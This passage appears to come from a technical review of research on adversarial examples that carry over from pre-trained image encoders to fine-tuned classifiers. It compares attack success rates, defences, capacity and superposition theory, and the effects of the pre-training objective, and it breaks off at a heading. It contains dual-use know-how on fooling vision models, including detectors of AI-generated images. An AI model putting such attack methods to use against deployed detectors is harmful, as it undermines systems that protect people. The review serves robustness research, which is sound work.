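*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested ResNet-18 encoders trained on ImageNet or CIFAR10 with 14 methods, nearly all self-supervised. It used each encoder to make universal perturbations of at most 10/255, then applied them to classifiers for four target datasets. The average attack success rate for each training method ranged from 61% to 88% for CIFAR10 encoders and from 67% to 83% for ImageNet encoders.

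Most of these classifiers kept the encoder frozen, so the attacker already had nearly the whole model. Full fine-tuning is a more informative test, and Zhou and colleagues tried it on one type of encoder, MoCo v2+. Their perturbations still worked well. In one example, however, an older kind of universal perturbation moved images out of their class on the original encoder, but the fine-tuned model classified them correctly, so whether an attack survives fine-tuning depends on the perturbation.

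Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, provide much more evidence on full fine-tuning. They used vision transformers, a type of network that splits an image into patches and processes them together. The models had three kinds of pre-training: AugReg, which uses labels; MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of images; and DINO, which learns matching representations for different views of an image. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ten datasets, then attacked it with perturbations of up to 10/255 made on the original pre-trained model. These are the average error rates after full fine-tuning:

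| Pre-training | A separate perturbation for each image | An earlier universal perturbation, PAP |
|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.4% | 34.4% |
| MAE | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| DINO | 88.1% | 23.0% |

The image-specific perturbations nearly always remained effective after full fine-tuning. They caused an average error rate of 93%, compared with about 95% after each of two parameter-efficient methods, LoRA and AdaptFormer. The clearest exception was a DINO model fine-tuned on house numbers, which had an error rate of 37%.

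PAP, the universal perturbation, was much less consistent. The DINO model fine-tuned on STL10 still classified about 96% of images correctly with PAP added, so researchers who used only PAP might have concluded that fine-tuning removes most of the weakness. Zhang and colleagues' universal perturbations could fail to reveal inherited weaknesses in the same way.

Zheng and colleagues count every mistake as a successful attack, even if the model would also have misclassified the clean image. This inflates the figures on difficult datasets, but it can't account for error rates near 90% on CIFAR10, which is about the error rate of random guessing.

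The weakness also extends beyond classification, where a model chooses one label per image. On a task that labels every pixel of a scene, a model built on an MAE encoder fell from 48.1 to 15.5 on the standard overlap score, which runs from 0 to 100. In object detection the drop was smaller, from 51.5 to 35.6 on a different score.

Another experiment used XCiT, an adversarially pre-trained transformer, as the encoder. After full fine-tuning, the same attack caused errors on fewer than 30% of images. XCiT also has a different architecture, so the difference may not be due to pre-training alone, but the result is consistent with that of the NICO swap.

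The largest study, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), covers 352 models built from 21 pre-trained backbones with four fine-tuning methods and four datasets. It tested about 20,000 pairs of models, using one model to make the attack and the other as the target. It also tested perturbations made using only the backbone. These did more damage than a strong attack that queries the target model repeatedly, and often nearly as much as an attack with full access to the target. Knowing the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the model was built.

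That finding doesn't hold for every task. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, tried the same backbone-only attack on detectors of AI-generated images, which keep their encoders frozen. They counted only images that the detector had classified correctly before the attack:

| Frozen encoder | Backbone-only attack | Full access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50% | 100% |
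| Swin | 51% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 28% | 62% |

Most of the weakness could be reached through the encoder. Musso and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the encoder and had examples of real and generated images, but couldn't see the detector's final layers. This attacker succeeded 100%, 99% and 56% of the time, close to the rates with full access. The backbone-only attack did worse because the attacker didn't know which features mattered for telling real images from generated ones. Its lower success rates made the encoder seem to account for only about half of the weakness.

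### How much of this is inheritance?

Frozen encoders provide only partial evidence that the weakness comes from the pre-trained model, because their weights never change. When fine-tuning updates the encoder, the most harmful perturbation direction can shift. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) argues mathematically that, in video models, changes to the backbone make the attacker's gradients less aligned with the final model's, so the attack transfers less well. The size of the shift should depend partly on how much the weights change. If a network is almost linear around an image, small weight changes preserve most of a perturbation's effect.

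Lei and colleagues report very high persistence after updating the encoder. They fine-tuned six encoders on STL10, then perturbed images to make the model assign them to a chosen class. Average success was 84% for one encoder and over 99% for the other five. An attack succeeds only if the model predicts the chosen class, so ordinary mistakes hardly inflate these figures. But Lei and colleagues describe applying the attack to the fine-tuned model, so it is slightly unclear whether the perturbations came from the original encoder or the updated one. If they came from the updated encoder, the results don't measure persistence.

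Most of these studies also have no from-scratch model in their main comparisons. Without one, a perturbation that works on the fine-tuned model could be exploiting either the shared weights or features that any model trained on similar images would learn. The second possibility is a real concern because, as Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, many supposedly uninformed attacks benefit from knowledge of the target's training data or its number of classes.

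Lei and colleagues' results with frozen encoders show how much the attacker's choice of data can matter. When the attacker developed perturbations on CIFAR10 and tested them on a dataset of animal photographs, the average success rate was 60.8%, compared with 97.7% when the attacker used the animal dataset for both. The encoders were the same, so the difference of about 37 points came from the attacker's data.

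The best-controlled evidence therefore comes from smaller experiments. Zhang and colleagues' test with the pre-trained model's perturbations and the earlier transfer experiment on handwritten digits both include models trained from scratch. The larger studies show that persistence is common across architectures and training methods, but we can't tell from them how much of it would disappear without the shared weights.

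### Defences against inherited weaknesses

If the weakness is in the encoder, defences that don't change the encoder shouldn't help much. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on traffic-sign classification still succeeded more than 50% of the time on average after adversarial training of the final classifier alone.

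They also altered the input images in 19 ways, including blurring, compression and added noise. Even with the strongest alterations, the perturbations from the 2023 study succeeded more than 40% of the time, and some alterations severely reduced clean accuracy at their mildest setting. Removing weights from the encoder barely helped until at least 60% were gone, by which point clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate the original, left the average attack success rate above 50%.

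Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the mismatch between the pre-training data and the target data, and to how easily the encoder loses what it has learned when its weights change. They think the attacks succeed because the encoder's weights stay stable during fine-tuning. Their method, Gen-AF, adversarially fine-tunes the whole model, with a small learning rate for the encoder and a penalty for disturbing the relationships between images in its feature space. It then recovers some accuracy by using clean images to retrain the layers that matter least for robustness.

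This works, but it can lower accuracy on clean images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* reports that in one case Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The same paper proposes ZePAD, which combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third that the defender trains on clean local data, and gives more weight to the answers of more confident branches. On images of house numbers, with encoders pre-trained on CIFAR10, ZePAD raised average accuracy under attack from 13.11% to 86.97%. It also raised clean accuracy from 66.41% to 94.59%, helped by the encoder trained on local data.

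Part of ZePAD's protection comes from adding networks that the attacker didn't use to make the perturbations. In one test on animal photographs, the original model scored 35.46% under attack. Adding the extra encoders without adversarial training raised this to 59.40%, and the full method reached 74.71%. The extra encoders alone therefore accounted for about 24 of the 39 points gained. This is further evidence that many of these perturbations depend on the particular encoder, and the gains may be smaller against an attacker who has all three encoders.

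A defence can also work against one kind of perturbation but not another. Zheng and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned an AugReg model on CIFAR10 using PAP's universal perturbations. The model then classified 97.89% of images correctly with PAP added, but only 26.25% with perturbations made separately for each image. Training on the image-specific perturbations instead gave 87.75% accuracy against those and 90.52% against PAP, but accuracy on clean images was about seven points lower than with PAP training.

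## Does a larger or different architecture pass on less weakness?

Most of the results so far come from ResNet-18, which is small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its size was part of the problem, because a network may rely more on non-robust features when its capacity, roughly the number of weights it has, is small for the task. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a small network might use any pattern that predicts the label, while a larger one has room for robust features that are harder to learn. If so, a larger backbone would have less weakness to pass on.

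### Five sizes of ResNet

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five ImageNet backbones on the same seven target datasets and attacked them with PGD-10. The smallest, ResNet-18, was 42.7 MB (about 11 million weights at four bytes each), and the largest, WideResNet-101-2, was 477 MB (about 125 million). From the smallest to the largest, average accuracy under attack rose from 16.71% to 29.64%, and the average decline ratio fell from 81.47% to 69.12%.

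Nearly all of the improvement comes from one dataset. On Alphabet, the synthetic letters, accuracy under attack rose from 2.90% with the smallest backbone to 80.00% with the largest. That alone adds 11 points to the seven-dataset average, out of a total rise of 13. These are the averages for the other six datasets, which all contain photographs:

| Backbone, from smallest to largest | Average accuracy under PGD-10, without Alphabet |
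|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.5% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 18.3% |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 21.2% |

An elevenfold increase in model size gained about two points on photographs, and ResNet-50 did worse than ResNet-18, which is half its size. The paper's summary shows a steady improvement with size across all seven datasets, but its per-dataset results imply that the summary's columns for ResNet-101 and WideResNet-50-2 are swapped. Correcting this puts ResNet-101 ahead of the larger WideResNet-50-2.

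Even a steady climb would be hard to interpret, because the fine-tuned model is always the same size as its backbone. A larger backbone might have fewer non-robust features to pass on, or fine-tuning might remove more of them. But the larger target model might also be more robust for reasons that have nothing to do with pre-training. To rule that out, one needs a from-scratch model at every size. The paper's 2021 supplement has them for three of the five sizes, and these are the averages over all seven datasets:

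| Architecture | From scratch, PGD-10 | Fine-tuned, PGD-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.5% | 16.7% | 38.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 49.6% | 21.1% | 28.5 points |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 45.5% | 23.4% | 22.1 points |

This at first seems to support the hypothesis. The models trained from scratch got worse with size, so a general benefit of size can't explain why the fine-tuned models improved.

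However, the from-scratch column consists of PGD-10 figures, which AutoAttack showed to be unreliable for from-scratch models on Pets and Flowers. If PGD-10 fails less often on larger from-scratch models, those figures would fall without any change in robustness. The gap between the two kinds of model narrows by 16.7 points, and 10 of those points come from the fall in the from-scratch figures. The rise in the fine-tuned figures could also be an artefact, if PGD-10 fails more often on larger fine-tuned models. That rise disappears when Alphabet is excluded.

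So the evidence for a capacity effect on photographs is weak. Running AutoAttack at all five sizes would help a lot. Repeating the earlier test with each backbone, adding its own universal perturbation to the target images, would also help because this measures shared weaknesses more directly than overall accuracy does.

### Why smooth fitting needs many weights

There are still theoretical reasons to expect capacity to matter, one of which concerns how steeply a network's output changes. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input a given distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. If the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least m, and each of these differences has Lipschitz constant L, then no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the prediction. A small L therefore guarantees some robustness.

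Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs a great many weights to be smooth in this sense and still fit its training data. Take n training examples with d input values each and some random noise in the labels. A network with p weights can typically fit them once p is about n. But if it fits them closely enough to reproduce part of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

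√(nd/p).

To keep this bound near 1, the network needs about nd weights, which is d times as many as it needs just to fit the data.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs with 150,528 colour values each, so nd is about 193 billion. The formula gives a bound of 131 for ResNet-18 and 39 for WideResNet-101-2. For Pets, with about 3,700 training photographs, it gives 7 and 2. These aren't estimates for real networks, because the formula leaves out constants and photographs vary in far fewer than 150,528 independent ways. But for a network of any given size, the ImageNet bound is about 19 times the Pets bound, regardless of d. A shortage of weights should therefore do more harm in pre-training than in fine-tuning, which fits the idea that the weakness starts in the backbone.

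The theorem is a lower bound, though. It implies that small networks can't fit their data smoothly, but not that ordinary training makes large ones smooth. It may not apply to ResNet-18, which misclassifies a sizeable share of its ImageNet training images and so doesn't fit them in the sense the theorem requires.

Other researchers have relaxed some of the theorem's conditions. The original proof needs isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this condition and proves a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. It also shows that, however many weights a network has, the Lipschitz constant of any function that fits the data must be at least of order n^(1/d). For ImageNet at full resolution, n^(1/d) is about 1.0001, so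 this limit matters only if the data have very few effective dimensions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a further extension, by Das and colleagues, from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common ones for classification. These results all concern networks fitted to a single dataset, so they leave open how much of a backbone's steepness survives fine-tuning on another.

### More features than dimensions

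A second line of theory looks at how a network stores its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ, and an input that contains the feature with strength aᵢ adds aᵢvᵢ to the representation. If every direction has length 1, a later layer that looks for feature j reads

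aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but that is impossible with more features than dimensions. On ordinary images the interference stays small because most features are absent, but an attacker can add many of them at once. If feature j overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others, raising all 400 by 0.05 adds 1 to the reading for j, as much as if j were fully present.

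Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might help explain adversarial examples. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that their toy network's vulnerability to attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) took this further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Across the networks, they varied the chance that each feature was present from 100% down to 10%, because such networks use more superposition when features are rare and so seldom interfere with each other. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one of the two attacks. But vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs,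 probably because each feature then interferes with only one other.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so these networks differ in more than their superposition. Gorton and Lewis partly addressed this by adversarially training networks on the same inputs. The adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension, and in one closely examined example, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. But some robust networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the number of features per dimension can't be the whole explanation.

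For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 models that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few directions from a large set. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust models, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features in the last stage as clean images did. They report 256 to 2,048 dimensions for the four stages they analysed, which matches ResNet-50 rather than ResNet-18, so it is slightly unclear which network they used.

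This experiment shows that robust training changes superposition, but the capacity hypothesis requires superposition to affect robustness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers an explanation in which adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. Superposition would then not be the cause of the weakness. But the discarded features had also interfered more with the others, on average, than the ones training kept, so it is hard to tell whether they were a problem because of what they responded to or because of how the network stored them.

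Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. In their artificial task, each input contains pieces of evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The network has to pass everything through m numbers before it scores the classes. For a linear network, the perturbation δ that best shifts the prediction from class s to class t is

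δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where W turns the input into the m numbers, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions that the network uses to score the two classes. PGD found nearly this perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. That isn't much evidence for superposition, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores, and it holds with or without overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also cautions that the formula doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

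Their comparison of different widths is more useful. This is the accuracy under attack:

| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls along each row as more classes share the same space. Adding classes also makes the task harder in other ways, so the best comparison is between networks with a similar number of classes. Accuracy under attack is 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. At least in this toy setting, a wider network is much more robust to attack on roughly the same task.

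Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers from scratch on four image datasets, with a narrow layer just before the classifier. They measured how each attack changed the scores of the classes it wasn't targeting, and compared those changes with the ones they expected from the overlaps in the classifier. On CIFAR10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. The design explains some of this difference, since in two dimensions any push towards one class moves all the other scores in a nearly fixed pattern. The correlation also describes the shape of the attack, so a model can have a high one without being any easier to fool.

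In a related experiment, Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, instead of adding a narrow layer. The embedding had 384 dimensions, but 95% of its variation fitted into 29 dimensions at the lowest weight decay and 6 at the highest. As that number fell, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A network's size in megabytes may therefore be a poor guide to how crowded its features are. They also note that larger models tend to be only slightly more robust in practice, and they claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

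Nobody in these studies fine-tuned a backbone on a new dataset, but the five ResNets allow a rough check. ResNet-18 has 512 last-layer dimensions for 1,000 ImageNet classes, or about two classes per dimension. The other four backbones have 2,048 dimensions, or about half a class per dimension. If crowding in the last layer were the main problem, robustness should jump between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and then level off. On Alphabet, robustness does jump between those two, from 2.90% to roughly 70%, judging by the averages. On the six photographic datasets, accuracy under attack falls instead, from 19.0% to 13.0%.

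Crowding among features deeper in the network could still matter. Fine-tuning on Pets replaces the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 37, which fit easily in 512 dimensions, so any inherited interference must be among features inside the extractor. Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results on interference there.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Every backbone in the capacity test was a ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image. Vision transformers, which process it in patches, might learn different features even at the same size.

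The evidence on the robustness of vision transformers seems contradictory. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found them more robust than convolutional networks and attributed this partly to their features, which contain less high-frequency information, meaning detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Adding other types of modules to the transformers improved clean accuracy but made them easier to fool. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found that attackers with full access to the models were extremely effective at fooling them, using perturbation budgets of about 8/255 on CIFAR10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

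Both can be true, because fooling a transformer may take a larger perturbation than fooling a ResNet, but one of 8/255 may still be enough. That is 16 times the limit in the ResNet comparison above. A strong attack of that size fools almost any model that hasn't had adversarial training, so testing at that size is little help in judging which architecture is better.

Neither result shows how much weakness each architecture passes on. Measuring that would require pre-training a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size on the same data, fully fine-tuning both, and attacking them alongside versions trained from scratch. The from-scratch transformer would be hard to train well, because transformers learn poorly from small datasets. Stevinson and colleagues' best from-scratch transformer reached about 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 95.44% for the from-scratch ResNet-18.

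The Downstream Transfer Attack experiments showed that transformers inherit weaknesses, but included no matched convolutional network for comparison. A benchmark of 40 backbones covers far more architectures, but it uses adversarial fine-tuning.

The closest thing to a matched comparison concerns image corruptions such as blur and noise, rather than adversarial attacks. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) compared Swin-T, a small transformer, with versions of ResNet-50, which is about the same size. After full fine-tuning, Swin-T kept more of its robustness to corruptions, even though some of the ResNets had been specially trained on altered images and Swin-T hadn't.

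Swin-T still lost less to corruption than the three ResNets when fine-tuning also included corrupted images for all the models. On ADE20K, where the task is to label every pixel of a scene, corruption cut Swin-T's score by 16.9% and the ResNets' scores by 25.3% to 28.2%. On COCO, an object detection dataset, the drops were 17.4% for Swin-T and 21.1% to 26.5% for the ResNets. The architecture may not explain the whole gap, because the usual recipe for training Swin includes heavy data augmentation, which the standard ResNet-50 recipe lacks.

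These results don't carry over to adversarial robustness. Like random noise, blur rarely moves an image in one of the few directions an attacker would choose, so a model can perform well on blurred images and still be vulnerable to attack.

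## How do the pre-training dataset and objective matter?

If a network relies on non-robust features because it is too small for its task, an easier task should help just as a larger network would. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the source dataset. They pre-trained one model on ten classes of ImageNet animals and another on CIFAR10, with 50,000 images each, then fine-tuned both on Pets and NICO:

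| Target dataset | Source dataset | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Decline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | ImageNet animals | 75.91% | 17.03% | 77.6% |
| Pets | CIFAR10 | 62.85% | 26.49% | 57.9% |
| NICO | ImageNet animals | 88.90% | 41.71% | 53.1% |
| NICO | CIFAR10 | 77.76% | 47.72% | 38.6% |

Pre-training on the ImageNet animals gave better clean accuracy and worse adversarial accuracy on both targets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to semantic content, roughly how much an image shows about the objects in it. They argue that more semantic content makes the source task harder, and that a harder task produces features that are more useful on other datasets but more often non-robust.

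Higher clean accuracy can't explain the whole gap. If the ImageNet-animals model's clean accuracy on Pets were 13 points lower, to match the CIFAR10 model's, its decline ratio would still be 73%, compared with 58% for the CIFAR10 model.

### Difficulty is not the only difference

CIFAR10 images also have lower resolution, with 3,072 colour values each, about a fiftieth as many as an ImageNet photograph at the usual size. Enlarging a small image adds no fine detail, so a network pre-trained on CIFAR10 is less likely to learn filters for it. Adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail, so a CIFAR10 backbone might pass on less vulnerability to them even if CIFAR10's labels were as hard to learn as ImageNet's.

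The datasets also differ in content. Four of CIFAR10's ten classes are vehicles, which are little help with cats and dogs. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so a subset averaging 5,000 per class has to merge several ImageNet classes into one. Each "animal" in the subset therefore probably covers several species or breeds.

It helps to line up all the Pets models, assuming that the network was again ResNet-18 and the attack again PGD-10 at ε = 0.5:

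| Starting point | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60.62% | 40.23% |
| CIFAR10 | 62.85% | 26.49% |
| ImageNet animals | 75.91% | 17.03% |
| All of ImageNet | 89.78% | 15.70% |

CIFAR10 pre-training added only two points of clean accuracy on Pets, so the model may have inherited little that was useful. The model trained from scratch lost most of its apparent robustness when AutoAttack replaced PGD-10, and the CIFAR10 model might too. The evidence here includes no published AutoAttack score for the CIFAR10 model, so its 9-point advantage over the model pre-trained on ImageNet animals could come from PGD-10 failing.

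The last two rows also don't fit the difficulty hypothesis well. Going from ten classes to 1,000 should make the source task much harder, but adversarial accuracy on Pets fell by only 1.3 points. On NICO it fell by about 13 points, from 41.71% to 28.33%. Full ImageNet also has about 25 times as many images as the subset, which may have offset some of the added difficulty.

With only two pre-training datasets, any difference between them could be the cause, and adding a second fine-tuning dataset can't show which one is. A better experiment would keep the photographs the same and change only the labels. ImageNet's classes form a hierarchy, so the same 50,000 photographs could be grouped into two, ten or a hundred classes. Experimenters could then repeat each version at three levels of detail by shrinking the photographs and enlarging them again. With three random initializations each, this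 would take 27 pre-training runs, which is feasible for a network as small as ResNet-18.

Researchers would fine-tune every backbone on the same targets, train models from scratch for comparison, and run AutoAttack at several values of ε. If difficulty matters, carry-over should rise with the number of labels at every level of image detail. If resolution matters, carry-over should fall as the photographs lose detail, however many labels there are. Because the number of labels is only a rough measure of difficulty, it would also help to record each backbone's accuracy on held-out source images.

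### Features that only some learning methods can use

Two backbones trained on the same images can learn different features if their training objectives differ. Besides supervised learning, three self-supervised objectives matter here. Contrastive learning pulls the embeddings of two altered copies of an image together and pushes them away from those of other images. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the model to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

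Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features that help a supervised network also help the other three. They treat a feature h as a filter that keeps only part of the information in each image. For a learning method T, they train an encoder f on the filtered images, freeze it and fit a linear classifier p on top. The feature's usefulness is the best accuracy such a classifier can reach:

U(h, T) = max over p of E[ 1{p(f(x)) = y} ],

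where 1{…} equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Some methods score lower than others even on ordinary images, so they divide by the accuracy U(T) that the same method reaches when it learns from unfiltered images:

relative usefulness = U(h, T) / U(T).

The filter builds a new dataset. For each photograph, Li and colleagues alter an unrelated image until a supervised network represents the two almost identically, then give the altered image the photograph's label. To make the useful signal non-robust, they use a network with standard training and allow only small alterations. For robust features, they use an adversarially trained network and put no limit on the alteration.

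These are the relative usefulness scores on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

A supervised network trained on non-robust features kept nearly two thirds of its normal accuracy, while a contrastive network kept about 7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one learning method rather than real features of the images. Their summary score for non-robust features should be the lowest score across all methods, but the reported value, 0.134, is higher than the contrastive score, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

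The difference is smaller on CIFAR10, where contrastive learning scored 0.433 with non-robust features and 0.791 with robust ones, so the non-robust features were still quite useful.

Self-supervised encoders also have non-robust features of their own. When Li and colleagues extracted features from a contrastive model on CIFAR10, a new contrastive encoder reached 60.02% accuracy with them, but a supervised network reached only 18.71% (chance is 10%). Features from a diffusion model followed the same pattern at lower accuracy, with 31.08% for diffusion and at most 18.07% for the others. Features from masked image modelling hardly fit this pattern, since they were about as useful to a contrastive encoder (21.65%) as to another masked model (22.19%).

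Part of the separation may come from data augmentation rather than the objective. Contrastive learning crops and recolours its images heavily, which could remove a faint pattern. An experiment with attacks on CIFAR10 gives this some support. At 4/255, perturbations that raised the usual contrastive loss cut classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. Without the augmentation and an extra network layer that contrastive training uses, accuracy fell to 59.76%. A simpler loss, which only pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original, lowered it to 33.20%. An attack on the classification loss left 0.78%, so a large gap remained, but more than half of the original gap between 70.31% and 0.78% depended on how the experimenters set up the contrastive attack.

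### What this predicts for fine-tuning

None of these experiments transferred a backbone to a new dataset, so any prediction about how feature preferences carry over is an inference. With linear probing, the classifier can use only the features the frozen encoder provides, so a self-supervised encoder should give it fewer of the non-robust features that supervised learning favours, though the encoder will have other non-robust features.

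Full fine-tuning is supervised, so the model can learn new non-robust features from the target labels. It also does less than self-supervised pre-training to preserve features that only help with matching crops or filling in patches. So if a self-supervised backbone has any robustness advantage, it should appear in linear probing and shrink after full fine-tuning.

A second prediction is that adversarial perturbations made on a supervised model will work poorly on a self-supervised one. As predicted, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between models trained with different methods, although they transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures.

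Differences in pre-training objective may not fully explain how well attacks transfer between newer backbones. Musso and colleagues made adversarial perturbations using one frozen encoder and tested them on detectors of AI-generated images built on another. Perturbations made on CLIP and Swin succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time against detectors using DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, while those made on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time against CLIP detectors and 28% against Swin detectors. A mismatch between objectives should hurt transfer in both directions, so the asymmetry suggests that DINOv2 is also a harder target for some other reason, which Musso and colleagues attribute to details of its architecture.

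However, a model can resist transferred perturbations without being adversarially robust. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that a small DINOv2 model performs well under blur, compression and greyscale conversion, but that plain PGD severely degrades its performance on every measure.

### Supervised and self-supervised ResNets after fine-tuning

The most direct test of the first prediction is *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. It takes seven self-supervised ResNet-50 backbones and a supervised one, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and transfers them to nine target datasets. These are the average decline ratios over 34 attacks:

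| Pre-training | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 60% | 46% |
| MoCo v3 | 51% | 42% |
| BYOL | 55% | 44% |
| Barlow Twins | 54% | 46% |
| VICReg | 54% | 46% |
| DINO | 57% | 46% |
| SwAV | 60% | 47% |
| SimCLR | 57% | 48% |

With a frozen backbone, the self-supervised models average about 55%, nearly five points better than the supervised one. After full fine-tuning, the difference is less than half a point. This matches the prediction, but it would also happen if full fine-tuning overwrote most of the differences between backbones, whatever kind of features they involve.

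The averages mix very weak attacks with very strong ones. On ImageNet, an attack that alters a single pixel lowers the supervised model's accuracy from 76.13% to 73.27%, while the strongest attacks leave all eight models at or near zero. A real attacker would use the strongest, so a decline ratio of 46% doesn't mean that about half of the correct answers are safe.

The detailed results also contain errors. For at least three of the nine targets, the fine-tuning tables list the same scores for every per-image attack, and on the Aircraft dataset these scores don't average to the figure below them. The averages may still be right, but readers can't check them from the published rows. Barlow Twins and VICReg have the same clean accuracy on Pets with a frozen backbone, and the same scores under several attacks. The two may be one network loaded twice, in which case the study covers only six self-supervised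 models.

Some self-supervised models are also more robust than the supervised model, while others are less robust. Under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.25 on Pets, again with frozen backbones, the supervised model scores 52.20%. MoCo v3, Barlow Twins, VICReg and BYOL score between 60.82% and 71.07%, while DINO, SimCLR and SwAV score between 43.00% and 48.07%. The same models score above and below the supervised one on ImageNet. MoCo v3 and SimCLR use the same contrastive loss, so the loss alone can't explain the order.

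Differences in the training recipe seem to matter more. All three versions of MoCo are contrastive, but their average decline ratio on ImageNet fell from 71% for the first to 52% for the second and 46% for the third. The second version added stronger augmentation and a small network used only during pre-training, and the third added another such network and larger batches. In a separate comparison, a BYOL model trained without colour distortion lost an average of 46% of its accuracy to universal perturbations, compared with 39% for the standard version.

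The supervised baseline is a weak control because it is PyTorch's standard ResNet-50, which was trained for less time and with much lighter augmentation than the self-supervised models. A supervised network with the same augmentation and training time might close the gap even with a frozen backbone.

Changing the architecture can also reverse the ranking. With a ResNet-50, MoCo v3 has a lower decline ratio on ImageNet than DINO (46% against 55%). With a vision transformer of similar size, DINO has the lower ratio (46% against 61%).

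The study also compared each backbone's decline ratio on ImageNet with its decline ratio after full fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, the rank correlation was 0.88, so the backbones that were least robust before fine-tuning tended to remain the least robust. For perturbations made separately for each image, the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.79 under linear probing.

This is compatible with the Downstream Transfer Attack experiments, in which per-image perturbations made on the backbone nearly always still worked after full fine-tuning and one universal pattern often didn't. Those experiments measured whether a particular perturbation still works, while a correlation between rankings measures whether the backbones stay in the same order. That order can change completely even if every model remains easy to fool. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from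 only eight models. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.8 for the lower one and from 0.5 to 1.0 for the higher one.

Self-supervised pre-training may keep some of its advantage outside classification. In one test of detecting people in photographs, with the backbone fine-tuned, the supervised model lost 89% of its score under attack, while the self-supervised models lost between 72% and 83%.

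### Masked autoencoders are weaker, not stronger

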